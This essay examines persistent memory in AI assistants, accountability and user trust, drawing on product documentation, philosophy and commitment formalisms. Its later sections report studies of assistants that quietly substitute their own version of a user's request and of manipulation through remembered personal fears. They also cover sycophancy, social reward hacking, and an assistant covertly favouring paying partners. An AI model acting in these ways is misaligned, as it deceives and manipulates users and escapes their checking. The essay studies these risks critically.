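# Persistent memory in AI assistants: accountability and user trust

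## How assistants remember, and what accountability and trust mean

Persistent memory in an AI assistant is information that the assistant keeps from past conversations and uses in later ones. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot all have some form of it now. A user who once mentioned that she is vegetarian gets meatless recipes a month later without asking for them, and a programmer can pick up a project without explaining it again. Before 2024, ChatGPT started each new conversation with little or no information from earlier ones.

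People disagree about how persistent memory affects responsibility. Some expect that an assistant that can recall what it said and promised will be easier to hold to account. Others worry that a shared history leads users to trust the assistant more than it deserves, depend on it, or fall for manipulation. A third group thinks accountability comes from records and responsible parties outside the assistant, rather than from its own memory. Much of this disagreement depends on what the products store, which is narrower than the word "memory" suggests.

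### How a memory reaches the model

A large language model, the program that writes an assistant's replies, does not by itself keep anything between conversations. Training sets its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns text into more text, and chatting with it doesn't change them. Any information specific to one user has to come in through the context window, the text that the model can read at one time. Within a conversation, the product gives the model the earlier messages again each time, so the assistant can follow the thread. A new conversation starts with an empty window. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes Claude in this condition as "stateless".

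The product therefore adds memory around the model. *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) calls this non-parametric memory, meaning that the information is stored in external files and the model's parameters don't change. A process extracts statements worth keeping from a chat, such as "the user is vegetarian", and the product stores them. When the user comes back, the product adds some or all of these statements to the text that the model reads before it answers.

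Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a benchmark of how models misuse stored facts, write the simplest version of this as a formula. Let M be the set of stored statements about a user and q her new question. The prompt p is then

p = [M ‖ q]

where ‖ means that the product joins the two pieces of text end to end, for instance with the memories as bullet points above the question. The model generates its answer from p. A memory has no special standing in this scheme; it is more text in the prompt, and it can colour an answer whether or not it has anything to do with the question. Two failures that *PersistBench* measures start here: cross-domain leakage, the use of a remembered fact in a conversation where it is irrelevant, and memory-induced sycophancy, agreement with a user's remembered beliefs where the question calls for an independent answer.

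It is harder to establish how closely real products follow the formula. Pulipaka and colleagues claim that assistants usually load a fixed set of memories. Their evidence is cases in which people extracted the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, and such evidence goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, now describes a more selective process, in which the assistant looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve a response and does not search the user's history every time. So M is better read as whatever the product selected than as everything it has.

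Search over past chats works differently. Here the product keeps the conversations themselves and fetches passages from them on demand. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude to list its tools and got back two that do this, one that searches earlier conversations for a topic and one that retrieves recent chats by date. He liked the arrangement because each search appears in the conversation as a visible step, whereas he had complained of ChatGPT's memory as a "dossier". When Anthropic released the search feature in August 2025, a spokesman insisted that it was not persistent memory at all and would build no user profile, as BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations* reported. (The broader definition above does cover it, since the assistant uses old conversations in new ones.)

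Stored statements and retrieved passages differ considerably in how well they support accountability. A stored statement is a selective paraphrase, usually about the user, written by a person or a program, while a retrieved passage includes what both the user and the assistant said. But retrieval helps only if the system runs a search and looks for the right thing.

### From a list of notes to a running summary

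OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced on 13 February 2024 that the company was testing memory with a small portion of users. A later company history, OpenAI's *Dreaming*, dates the launch to April 2024. In this early version, ChatGPT kept a list of "saved memories" and added to it during a conversation, mostly on a strong cue such as an explicit request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI now compares the experience to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

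On 10 April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to all of a user's past conversations, first for paying subscribers, with a lighter version for free users from June. The change relied on a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming, which composes a memory from many chats without being asked. A rebuilt version followed on 4 June 2026, as *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that day. ChatGPT now continually rewrites a broad summary of the user, and the old list remains as a legacy option.

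Google made the same change more gradually. It let users save facts about themselves in late 2024, and on 13 February 2025 Gemini began to draw on earlier chats. In *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*, Citron (2025) presented this as an end to "starting over from scratch". That August, Google introduced personalisation from past chats, switched on by default. In March 2026 it added a way to import memories from a competitor's assistant. Google's *Make the switch* explains that the user pastes a ready-made request into the old assistant, which writes a summary of her preferences, and then pastes the summary into Gemini.

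Anthropic started with search and later added generated memory. The older version of this memory combined a user's chats into a summary every 24 hours. The current version, which the company has been moving users to in 2026, saves individual topics during the conversation, so a changed deadline is available in the next chat.

Microsoft announced memory for the consumer version of Copilot on 4 April 2025. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026), an essay on how companies sell the feature, quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as writing that Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". Microsoft moved more slowly with its workplace product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. A notice from the company to administrators put the general release of personalisation from chat history at mid-September 2026, after a preview that began in November 2025.

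Suleyman's sentence fairly summarizes how the whole industry moved between 2024 and 2026 from storing remarks to building a profile of a person. It doesn't cover anything that Copilot said.

### What users can see, correct and delete

ChatGPT draws on the widest range of material, including past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. The user can read a summary, type corrections into it, and sometimes open a list of sources under a reply to see which chat or file contributed. OpenAI warns that neither the summary nor the list is complete.

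Claude organizes what it remembers into topics, which cover the user's role and projects, the people and places in her life, how she likes to communicate, and the state of ongoing work. She can open, rewrite or delete each topic in the settings, and Anthropic states that everything Claude remembers appears there. When Claude refers to an earlier conversation, it links to that conversation.

In November 2026, Google introduced a Memory summary page for Gemini. The page sorts what Gemini remembers into categories such as important relationships, professional background, travel and devices, and fitness, and shows users when an item was added or changed, according to WAM's *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026). It is officially for adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reported that it already worked on a free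 account abroad.

Copilot relies more on conversation to manage memory than the other three assistants do. A user can ask "What do you know about me?" to get a summary, tell Copilot to remember or forget something, and then ask again to check. Microsoft says Copilot remembers key details such as the user's name, interests and goals.

The companies handle sensitive facts differently. Microsoft says that Copilot does not remember demographic or other sensitive data. Claude leaves health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of memory unless the user opts in, and it refuses to remember some items (government ID numbers, criminal history, immigration status) even on request. OpenAI says that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it, and recommends a temporary chat to avoid this.

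Users are most likely to make mistakes when deleting information, because a conversation and the memory drawn from it are usually stored separately. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT does not necessarily remove a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat. To remove a fact, the user has to delete it everywhere it occurs, and OpenAI may still keep a log of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. In the current version of Claude, memory entries also remain after the chats that produced them are deleted, and Microsoft gives the same warning about Microsoft 365 Copilot. OKDIARIO's *Qué sabe de ti tu asistente de IA*, a Spanish guide to these settings, reports from Google's help pages that telling Gemini to forget a subject does not always work well, so a user who wants it gone should delete the chats instead.

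These controls are better than what existed in 2024, but they only cover what the assistant stores about the user. A user with a complaint about the assistant needs something else.

### User profile and conduct record

A *user profile* is the part of memory that holds facts about the user and the user's preferences and beliefs. A *conduct record* is a record of what the assistant said, promised and did. Both could be stored in the same file, and people commonly call both "what the assistant remembers", which is probably why they so easily switch from one to the other when arguing about memory.

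Current products mainly keep profiles of their users, as the lists above suggest. The clearest evidence is how OpenAI evaluates memory. It names three aims for the 2026 system: to carry forward useful context, to follow preferences and constraints, and to stay current as time passes. The test cases are a photographer's equipment, a vegetarian's meal plans, and a traveller who has since gone home. Each one tests whether the system gets a fact about the user right, so a system could do well on all three without keeping any record of its own commitments.

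An invented case illustrates the gap. In March a user complains to her assistant that her home insurance costs too much. They go through the policy and find that she is paying for cover she does not need, and the assistant says it will warn her before she renews. That is a *commitment*, an action the assistant has told someone it will perform, under a stated condition or by a stated time. The user is its *creditor*, the person who is owed the action and may release the assistant from it. In June she opens a new conversation and asks how to renew.

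If the assistant has only a profile, that profile may well contain the name of her insurer, the month of renewal and her dislike of telephone calls. The assistant can then direct her to the right web form without suggesting a call. Personalisation has worked as designed, but it has helped her renew the overpriced policy faster. An assistant that can search past chats could find the March conversation, but "how do I renew?" does not refer to an earlier discussion, so the search may never run. A conduct record would contain a March entry showing that the assistant had agreed to warn her and had not yet done so. If the product shows the model that entry in June, the assistant might warn her.

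None of the companies prohibits such an entry in its assistant's memory. The topics Claude's memory covers include ongoing work, and a free-text summary of a user's finances could mention in passing that the assistant had offered to warn her. But that would happen only by chance, since the published aims don't include recording such offers.

A more basic reason a profile makes a poor conduct record is that it gets rewritten. OpenAI promotes its new system's ability to revise "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. That is clearly right for a profile, where stale facts are a nuisance. A conduct record has to keep the old entry, because later events don't change what the assistant said at the time. Users should be able to correct what an assistant believes about them, but a record of promises can't settle disputes if either side can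 reword it unnoticed. Products differ in how well they track changes. Gemini's dates of change help a little, as does the version history that ChatGPT offers for saved memories on some plans. On Claude's plans for organisations, the audit log does not include individual members' edits to memory.

Two things already in use come closer to a conduct record. The first is the ordinary chat history, which shows word for word what the assistant said. Microsoft says Copilot keeps it for 18 months on personal accounts unless the user deletes it sooner. The woman with the insurance policy could scroll back to March and find the promise. But a transcript doesn't flag promises, track whether they are still open, or record that a warning was never given, so someone has to compare the March and June chats to notice a lapse.

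The other is a tool for developers, in which Claude keeps files of its own notes and checks them before it starts a task. Anthropic says these notes can help with past decisions, among other things, so a developer could have the model log its commitments there. But the model can also update and delete those files, so it could change or erase the record used to judge its conduct.

Memory transferred between companies shows the same bias. The quick way to import memory into Gemini transfers a summary of preferences, which would include the user's dislike of telephone calls but very likely omit the promise made in March. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reports that Google also accepts an upload of the full chat history, which would transfer at least the wording of the promise. The new assistant would then be in the odd position of having a record of a promise made by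 another company's product.

### Accountability, trust and reliance

Accountability means that conduct can be traced, someone must explain it, and failure leads to correction or a cost. All three are necessary. In the insurance case, the March transcript makes the conduct traceable, but that is little use to the woman if nobody has to answer when she asks why the warning never came. An explanation alone still leaves her with the policy. Correction might mean warning her now, while she can still cancel, or changing the product so that the next promise reaches the model in time. A cost might be a refund, a fine, or the loss of a customer.

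The definition does not specify who the "someone" is. An assistant can generate an explanation, including a statement of what it should have done, but the three camps disagree about whether that discharges the duty or whether only a company or a person can do so. Memory bears most directly on traceability. It may make the other two parts easier to secure, but it does not provide them by itself.

Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust from reliance by how each goes wrong. In her example, Kant's neighbours used his famously regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits. Trust, on Baier's account, is reliance on another's good will, so misplaced trust can be betrayed as well as disappointed.

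An assistant falls somewhere between a tool we rely on and a person we trust. If a calendar fails to sound an alarm, its owner is annoyed, but it is worse when a friend says "I'll warn you before you renew" and then helps fill in the renewal form. An assistant that does the same has made a friend's promise without anything as dependable as the calendar's alarm to keep it. Software may have no good will to rely on, in which case a user who trusts the assistant has mistaken what kind of thing it is, but the marketing encourages that mistake. Gaertner observes that companies present memory as "being known", which sounds like something a friend does, while Google's own demonstration shows the user handing over a log. The user may also have trusted the company behind the assistant, which can betray her even if a program can't.

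*Warranted trust* is trust that matches how reliable the assistant is at the task at hand. If an assistant always recalls the name of a user's insurer but keeps only one promise in ten, trust in its recall is warranted but trust in its promises is not. When an assistant has a good profile of a user, she sees accurate recall in every conversation and may mistake it for evidence that the assistant keeps its promises. Users can also trust too little, as when they double-check something the assistant never gets wrong. The definition uses reliability because experiments can measure reliability but not good will. Baier's distinction is therefore more useful for understanding what a user has lost than for scoring a product.

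*Dependence* is reliance that the user finds hard to reduce even when it no longer serves her. Someone who consults an assistant twenty times a day to save time, but could stop next week, is a heavy user but not a dependent one. *Lock-in* is narrower and refers to the difficulty of leaving an assistant because the accumulated history is lost or hard to move. Import tools such as Google's reduce lock-in but may do little about dependence, which can carry over to the next assistant along with the user's preferences.

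*Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. Influence isn't manipulative merely because it uses personal information, as the vegetarian recipes do, or because it persuades, as good advice does. Ireri fears that memory makes the boundary between usefulness and manipulation "perilously thin", and the insurance case illustrates this. Suppose the profile also records that a burglary two years ago left the woman anxious about being alone in the house. An assistant that tells her in June which parts of the policy cover burglary, and what they cost, uses that fact to inform her decision. If it instead brings up the burglary just as she hesitates over the price, so that she stops comparing policies and renews, it uses the same fact to bypass her judgement. The stored sentence is the same in both cases, so reading it in her settings would not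 tell her how the assistant will use it.

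## The view that memory makes an assistant more accountable

People who expect memory to make an assistant more accountable mostly have a conduct record in mind, though they tend to call it "memory". *Memory Should Make Agents Accountable*, a short online essay from 2026, states this view most directly. It argues that without memory, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps instead of only answering questions) has no history of decisions that anyone can hold it to. It recommends that long-running agents keep something like an autobiography of their work, including what failed and what they committed to. The essay also recognises a danger, and looks for the kind of memory that makes an agent "more accountable instead of merely more convincing".

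The reasons behind the view are older than chatbots, and the best of them come from people who weren't writing about chatbots at all.

### Answering for earlier advice

Suppose the advice in the insurance case was wrong. In March the assistant told the woman she was paying for cover she didn't need, so she dropped it, and in June she needs it. She opens a new conversation and asks why the assistant gave her that advice.

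If the March conversation is out of reach, the model can only generate a plausible reason for advice it has no trace of. It can't tell whether it misread the policy or she left something out. It can produce an apology, but only for whatever she reports, and if she has misremembered, it has no grounds to disagree. With the conversation in its context window, the model can find the clause it misread, correct the advice, and check whether the same misreading spoiled anything else it told her. (Even then, the transcript holds the reasons the assistant gave in March, which may not be what actually produced the advice.)

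This argument from answerability has a philosophical precedent in the 1690s. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thing at different times and places. He held that consciousness makes it the same, so a person extends as far back as their consciousness reaches to past actions. Locke based "all the right and justice of reward and punishment" on this identity. For him, asking whether someone is the same person means asking whose action it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* quotes his description of "person" as a "Forensick Term appropriating Actions and their Merit", with "forensic" meaning belonging to the courts.

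Locke argued that if Socrates awake and Socrates asleep share no consciousness, punishing the waking man for the sleeping man's thoughts is like punishing someone for what his twin did. An assistant that in June has no memory of the advice it gave in March is in much the same position as the waking Socrates.

In *Memory as Ontology*, a design proposal for long-lived AI agents, Li (2026) argues that an AI system's identity consists entirely of its memory. In Li's thought experiment, an AI system has run for six months when its owner replaces the underlying model and loads all the old memories into the new one. Li considers this the same system. If the owner instead keeps the model but swaps in another system's memories, Li considers the original to have died. Li is arguing about identity more than accountability, and explicitly takes no position on consciousness. But the proposal is relevant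 to accountability because companies replace their models often. A user who complains in June may well be talking to a different model from the one that advised her in March, and a shared memory could connect the two.

But people hold each other responsible for forgotten acts all the time. A driver who has no memory of a collision still has to pay for the other car. Locke himself raised this problem in a passage that the university course blog *Locke on Identity* reproduces. "But is not a man drunk and sober the same person?" he asks, and why else do we punish him for what he did when drunk, even if he is never afterwards conscious of it? He answered that human courts cannot tell real forgetting from pretended forgetting, so they punish on proof of the deed. He supposed that on Judgement Day no one would have to answer for what he knows nothing of. This awkwardly implies that if a drunkard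 has really forgotten what he did, a court that fines him wrongs him because it lacks better evidence. It seems more natural to say that he owes the fine because he committed the act.

Locke's early critics pointed to the same weakness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Joseph Butler objected in 1736 that someone can be the person who did a thing without being conscious of it now. In 1785, Thomas Reid described a general who remembers capturing an enemy standard as a young officer. The officer remembered being flogged as a schoolboy for robbing an orchard, but the general has forgotten the flogging. If being the same person depends on memory, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, yet the general is not the same person as the boy. The same could easily happen with an assistant that rewrites its memory. Its April summary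 may mention the March advice, while its June summary, which builds on April's, leaves it out. That omission would be a poor reason to say that the assistant is no longer accountable for the advice in June.

Locke's modern defenders include Strawson (2015), who argues in *The Secrets of All Hearts* that it is a mistake to think Locke meant memory by "consciousness". That may well be a sound defense of Locke, but it doesn't help anyone apply his theory to assistants, because if consciousness isn't memory, giving an assistant memory doesn't give it what Locke cared about. Locke's persons can also be happy or miserable, which is why reward and punishment matter to them, and a stored transcript doesn't give an assistant that capacity.

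A worse consequence of tying responsibility to memory is that deleting the memory would end the responsibility, so a company could clear its assistant of responsibility for bad advice by deleting a file. Li's proposal guards against something like this by forbidding outsiders to delete a system's core memories, but such a rule could conflict with the controls that let users delete what an assistant has stored.

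A more modest, practical claim than Locke's theory still holds. An assistant that can read its earlier advice is better placed to account for it than one that can't. The drunkard is responsible and owes the fine whether or not he remembers, but he can't explain himself or apologise for anything in particular until someone tells him what happened. He doesn't need to recover the memory itself, since a police report would be enough, as a transcript would be for an assistant.

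### Carrying a promise forward

If a system promises in March to do something in June but retains nothing from March, it can keep the promise only by luck, so it needs some record of the promise. Computer scientists worked out fairly exactly what such a record should contain for multiagent systems, in which programs built by different parties trade and cooperate with one another.

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as

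c = C(x, y, G, p)

Here x is the debtor, who makes the commitment, and y is the creditor, who receives it. The discharge condition p is the state of affairs that fulfils it. G is the context group, the organisation or community whose norms apply, and it works as a court of appeal when debtor and creditor disagree. A later essay by Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, adds that commitments are conditional by default. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* accordingly uses the form C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), in which the debtor undertakes to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. The March promise would then be

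C(assistant, user, she sets out to renew, the assistant warns her first)

Singh lists six things that can be done to a commitment, and who can do each. The right-hand column applies them to the insurance case.

| Operation | Who performs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor | The assistant says it will warn her |
| Discharge | The debtor, by acting | The warning reaches her before she renews |
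| Cancel | The debtor, within the group's rules | In April the assistant tells her it can't give the warning after all |
| Release | The creditor or the group | She tells the assistant not to bother |
| Delegate | The new debtor or the group | Another assistant takes over the duty to warn her |
| Assign | The creditor, if authorised, or the group | She hands the matter to her husband, whom the assistant must now warn |

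The commitment is conditional until June, when she asks how to renew. Her question meets the condition, and the commitment becomes "detached", the technical term for due. If the assistant doesn't warn her before she renews, it has violated the commitment. If the insurer had withdrawn the policy in May, the commitment would have expired with neither side at fault.

Fornara and Colombetti (2002) specify commitments in a form that programmers can implement. They treat a commitment as a class of objects, which is a template for data and the operations a program may perform on them. They define a message's meaning by its effect on those objects, so a message that makes a promise creates a commitment object. *A commitment-based approach to agent communication* (Colombetti, 2004) gives the contents of commitments a temporal form, which is needed to represent a promise to act by Friday. Both works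 are meant for open environments, where agents built by independent designers interact. The user of an assistant is in a similar position, since she can't inspect the model and has to rely on the messages it has sent her.

A *commitment ledger* applies this to an assistant. It is a running list of open, fulfilled and released commitments that the assistant consults before acting, and each entry could be one of these objects. The ledger would help when the user asks "how do I renew?" without mentioning March, because the system would check every open commitment to her against what she is now doing, rather than having to guess that an old conversation is relevant. The assistant would still need a way to recognise that her question makes the antecedent true, and in practice it would probably rely on the model's judgement.

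The formal account supports this argument only in part, since a promise can oblige an assistant that no longer remembers it. Singh insists that commitments hold or fail in the world and not in any agent's mind, and in the later essay he says that they can exist whatever the parties believe. So the assistant still owes the warning in June even if it has lost every trace of March. Dropping the promise from a rewritten summary doesn't cancel it, since forgetting isn't one of the six operations, and saying "done" doesn't discharge it. Memory lets the assistant keep the promise, but the obligation exists without it, much as the drunkard's fine does. The user can therefore show that the assistant broke its word without proving anything about what it knew.

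Singh also distinguishes practical commitments, which are about what the debtor will bring about, from dialectical ones, in which the debtor claims that something is true. "You don't need this cover" is a dialectical commitment. A ledger could in principle record such claims too, and would then support answerability as well as promise-keeping, but an assistant makes so many claims that someone would have to choose which to record.

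Two of the slots, the debtor and the context group, are hard to fill for a consumer product. The debtor might be the assistant or the company behind it. Singh allows a group to count as a single agent, as a corporation does when it signs a contract, so the company and its software could be the debtor together. In Singh's example of a context group, eBay can penalise a seller who fails to ship the goods owed to a buyer. An assistant's provider likewise runs the platform on which the assistant makes its promises. If the provider is also the debtor, the user has to appeal to the party that broke the promise.

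*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) applies these ideas to agents built on language models. Foster describes an agent's memory as stored state that has consequences for its future "decisions, commitments, and identity", and suggests that the surrounding software should attach commitments to the agent explicitly. He would have that software check, among other things, that an agent never holds two conflicting commitments at once. He leaves open what happens when someone copies an agent. In the case of the ledger, if two copies both carry the March entry, it isn't obvious whether the woman should get one warning or two, or whether either copy may leave the job to the other. Foster sets governance and accountability aside as subjects that need their own treatment, so his paper supports only the part of the view that concerns commitment.

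*Memory Should Make Agents Accountable* also concedes that an agent's memory of itself can turn into a "hallucinated autobiography". A ledger could then list a promise nobody made, or mark a promise as kept when it wasn't. As a remedy, the essay proposes writing down what the agent may remember and must forget, in a document that people can review and compare across versions. How often models act on the commitments they can see has to be measured.

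### Dealing with the same provider again

Even a perfect ledger would not explain why the company that runs it should care. Russell Hardin's *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) offers an answer that doesn't require good will. In a passage quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, Hardin says that I trust you because "You value the continuation of our relationship" and so have your own reasons to take my interests into account. He calls this encapsulated interest, because my interests have become part of yours. A garage makes more from servicing a regular customer's car for ten years than from one invented repair, so the customer can trust it without supposing that the mechanic likes her.

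*Probing the links between trustworthiness trust and emotion* contrasts Hardin's account with two others. In one, outside constraints such as contracts and courts are enough to produce trust. In the other, trust rests on genuine concern for the other person, which is close to Baier's good will. In Hardin's account, the incentive to be trustworthy comes from the relationship itself. This makes the account easy to apply to assistants, because even if the software has no interests, a company that sells subscriptions has an interest in renewals.

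Some philosophers deny that this is trust. According to *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, Laurence Becker argued that this calculating sort of trust reduces to knowledge and power, a charge the chapter considers too simple. The dispute hardly matters for accountability, because a user who can correctly predict that a provider will keep its word has warranted trust in the sense that is relevant here.

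The harder question is when the provider's interest is strong enough, and a short calculation helps. Let r be the profit the provider makes from a user in each period, say a month, for as long as she stays. Let d be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of profit next month. If she leaves now, the provider loses

L = dr + d²r + d³r + …

Multiplying both sides by d gives the same series without its first term, so L − dL = dr, and therefore L = dr / (1 − d).

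The provider suffers this loss only if the user finds out about the broken promise, which has probability q, and then leaves because of it, which has probability l. The expected loss is q × l × L. Against it stands g, the one-off gain from breaking the promise. In the insurance case g might be a commission on the renewal, or just the money saved by not building the machinery that would have produced the warning. The provider does at least as well by honouring the promise when

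g ≤ q × l × d × r / (1 − d)

In an invented example with r = 20, d = 0.9 and g = 30, the loss if the user leaves for good is 0.9 × 20 / 0.1 = 180. If she has long forgotten the March conversation, so that q is only 0.05, but would probably leave if she found out (l = 0.8), the expected loss is 7.2. That is less than g, so breaking the promise is the better choice. If q is 0.5 instead, the expected loss rises to 72, and honouring the promise is better. But if l then falls to 0.1 because leaving has become a nuisance, the expected loss is only 9, and breaking the promise is better again.

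With these numbers, q × l has to reach 30/180, or one in six. If l is 0.8, the user needs to notice about 21 per cent of broken promises. If l is 0.1, the expected loss is only 18 even if she notices every one.

Memory makes a user more likely to notice a broken promise only if she can see the record. If the assistant fails to give a warning it promised, an entry that only the model or the company can read won't help her notice. The ordinary chat history helps if she thinks to look, and a visible list of open promises would help more because it would remind her to check.

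The same shared history can change the other terms. If personalisation makes her likely to stay longer, the provider might weigh the future more heavily. Raising d from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the cost of losing her from 180 to 380, which strengthens the incentive to keep promises. But the history may also lock her in, which would lower l. With q at 0.5 and l at 0.1, the expected loss is only 19 even at the higher cost, still short of 30.

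The calculation treats each user separately, but one widely shared screenshot of a broken promise could drive away thousands of customers. It also assumes that the provider decides whether to honour each promise, but a company with millions of users is more likely to make a single decision about whether to build a ledger at all. That decision depends on the average user, so a user who checks carefully and would leave at the first broken promise gets little protection if most others never check.

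## The view that shared history entrenches misplaced trust

A broken promise hurts a provider only if the user notices it and then leaves. Critics of persistent memory think that a long shared history makes both less likely. They argue that the user comes to trust the assistant for reasons that have little to do with how often it is right. By the time this misplaced trust matters, she has stopped checking the assistant's answers and would lose a lot by switching. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, comes closest to describing the whole process, though other writers make better arguments for parts of it.

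### How trust can grow without reliability

The process starts when a user feels cared about. A colleague who asks how your sister's operation went probably cared enough to remember it. An assistant can ask the same question because a program has added "sister: operation in May" to its prompt, and users may respond in much the same way. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the brain reacts to social rewards, such as the sense that someone understands us, much as it does to material ones. The paper also retells a story about ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules. The secretary of its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

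Kirk and colleagues name three things that lead people to see a relationship where there might only be a series of transactions: continuity, in which past exchanges shape later ones; irreplaceability, the sense that a substitute wouldn't be the same; and interdependence, in which each side's behaviour affects the other. Memory contributes to all three, because recall provides continuity, accumulated knowledge makes the assistant harder to replace, and replies that change with what the user says give an impression of mutual influence. This was largely a prediction in early 2025, when most assistants still began each chat afresh.

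Users tell an assistant more once they feel that it is on their side. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, warn that people who trust an assistant's intentions too much may disclose highly sensitive information. Users also disclose more because it saves effort. Gaertner quotes a ChatGPT prompt suggested in a newsletter for busy women in midlife: "Remember that I'm a working mom juggling two kids and a creative business." He grants that not having to explain all this every time is a real relief. Users get that relief immediately, whether or not the advice that follows is good.

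The replies then fit her better. Some of this is real improvement, since an assistant that has stored that she is self-employed can skip the tax rules for employees. But the replies also come to match the tone, length and layout she prefers, and the assumptions she likes to start from. Yao separates the literal content of a message from what the system infers from everything around it. Each reply leaves some of those inferences in the context, where they shape the next reply, and her corrections and compliments adjust them. After a few months she can type "same as last time" and get what she wanted. None of this improves the model's knowledge of tax law, and her compliments are poor evidence of that knowledge because she can judge a reply's tone far better than the deduction it recommends.

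A smoother assistant seems like a better one, so she trusts it more and checks it less. Yao expects users at this stage to hand over harder tasks and let small mistakes pass, because correcting them interrupts the flow. If another system contradicts the familiar one, they tend to dismiss the unfamiliar one. The decline in checking also reinforces itself. Suppose the assistant gets 10 out of every 100 answers wrong. If she checks half its answers, she finds about 5 errors per 100 answers. If she checks one in twenty, she finds about 1 error per 200 answers, so the assistant seems ten times more accurate even though its error rate hasn't changed.

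By then it is hard to leave. She would have to explain everything again to a new assistant, and Yao expects some users to experience something like withdrawal, especially if they lose access against their will. Leaving gets harder as the history grows, and would do so just as fast if the assistant were getting worse.

Yao's paper presents a theory without data and centers on one scene, which Yao presents as common. A tired employee refuses to write a report about a mistake at work. The assistant keeps bringing up her fear for her job and her past successes, and finally tells her that "the fact is that you're still here, talking with me". She writes the report, feels rather proud, and trusts the assistant more. Yao uses the term *alignment drift* for the way replies gradually come to depend more on the history of an interaction and less on the current message. Yao argues that drift can slow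 but never reverse while the conversation continues, because the old material stays in the context. That seems too strong for persistent memory, since products select and rewrite what they store and users can delete it. Yao also assumes that systems choose the replies most likely to keep people talking, which depends on how a company trains its model.

*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) provides experimental support for a narrower claim. It studies cases where an assistant uses its accumulated picture of a user as a reason to contest or redirect her latest request. Given controlled interaction histories, all the assistants retained such interpretations, but they differed in whether they acted on them. Some substituted their own version of the request, and people still completed the task, but the result was less faithful to their instruction. When assistants openly resisted, people completed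 fewer tasks, but whatever they sent was what they had meant to send. A user who has stopped checking would notice the resistance but could easily miss the substitution.

### When trust or dependence becomes inappropriate

Relying heavily on a doctor or a spouse is not usually considered wrong in itself, so critics need to explain how relying on an assistant is different. An overlapping group of researchers, mostly at Google, tries to do this in a second paper, *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues). They start from four values that decent human relationships respect (benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care) and ask how a relationship with an assistant could violate each. It violates benefit if the assistant harms the user directly, for instance with bad advice that she follows because it seems to come from a friend. It violates flourishing if the assistant's constant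 agreement keeps her from questioning herself.

Dependence bears on both autonomy and care. Manzini and colleagues describe emotional attachment as ranging from something like a child's fondness for a toy to a bond that the user finds difficult or impossible to break. A user with the strongest kind of attachment can no longer decide freely, and someone could exploit the bond to get her to believe or do what she otherwise wouldn't. People also depend on each other unevenly, but a person who takes advantage of a friend has to face the friend's anger or lose her respect, and those sanctions don't work on an assistant.

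According to Ireri, a lawsuit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleges that a chatbot's memory "stockpiled intimate personal details" and built a psychological profile that kept him engaged. Ireri cautions that it is difficult to show a memory feature caused such a harm.

Care concerns material dependence, where leaving is practically difficult. In an example from *The Code That Binds Us*, a visually impaired person decides against joining a programme that helps people get around cities, because an assistant already does this. If the developer later drops the feature, the user has neither. This dependence is inappropriate because the developer never committed to maintaining the service or to reducing the harm if it ended. In early 2023, the company behind Replika, an AI companion app, removed some features, and users said they felt they had lost a best friend.

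The same group's paper on trust treats trust in an assistant as justified if the assistant is competent at the task and aligned with the user's interests, and the developer has to meet both conditions as well. Their example is an assistant that seems to book holidays to suit the user but favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access. Such an assistant might never get a date wrong, so the user could be justified in trusting it to make the booking but not to choose the flight. Because she sees only the booking, experience won't necessarily teach her the difference.

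Kirk and colleagues are more concerned with how the relationship affects the user's judgement. They use *socioaffective alignment* to mean fitting an AI system to human goals while taking account of how the system and the user's psychology change each other. Over a long relationship, an assistant can influence both what a user wants and what she approves of, though developers usually treat her wants as fixed and her approval as evidence that the assistant has met them. If a year of flattery has given her a taste for agreement, she will rate agreeable answers highly, and the developer will read the ratings as success. Kirk and colleagues call this *social reward hacking*, and it can happen without anyone intending it. The system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that produce longer chats, more disclosure or better ratings at the expense of her long-term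 well-being.

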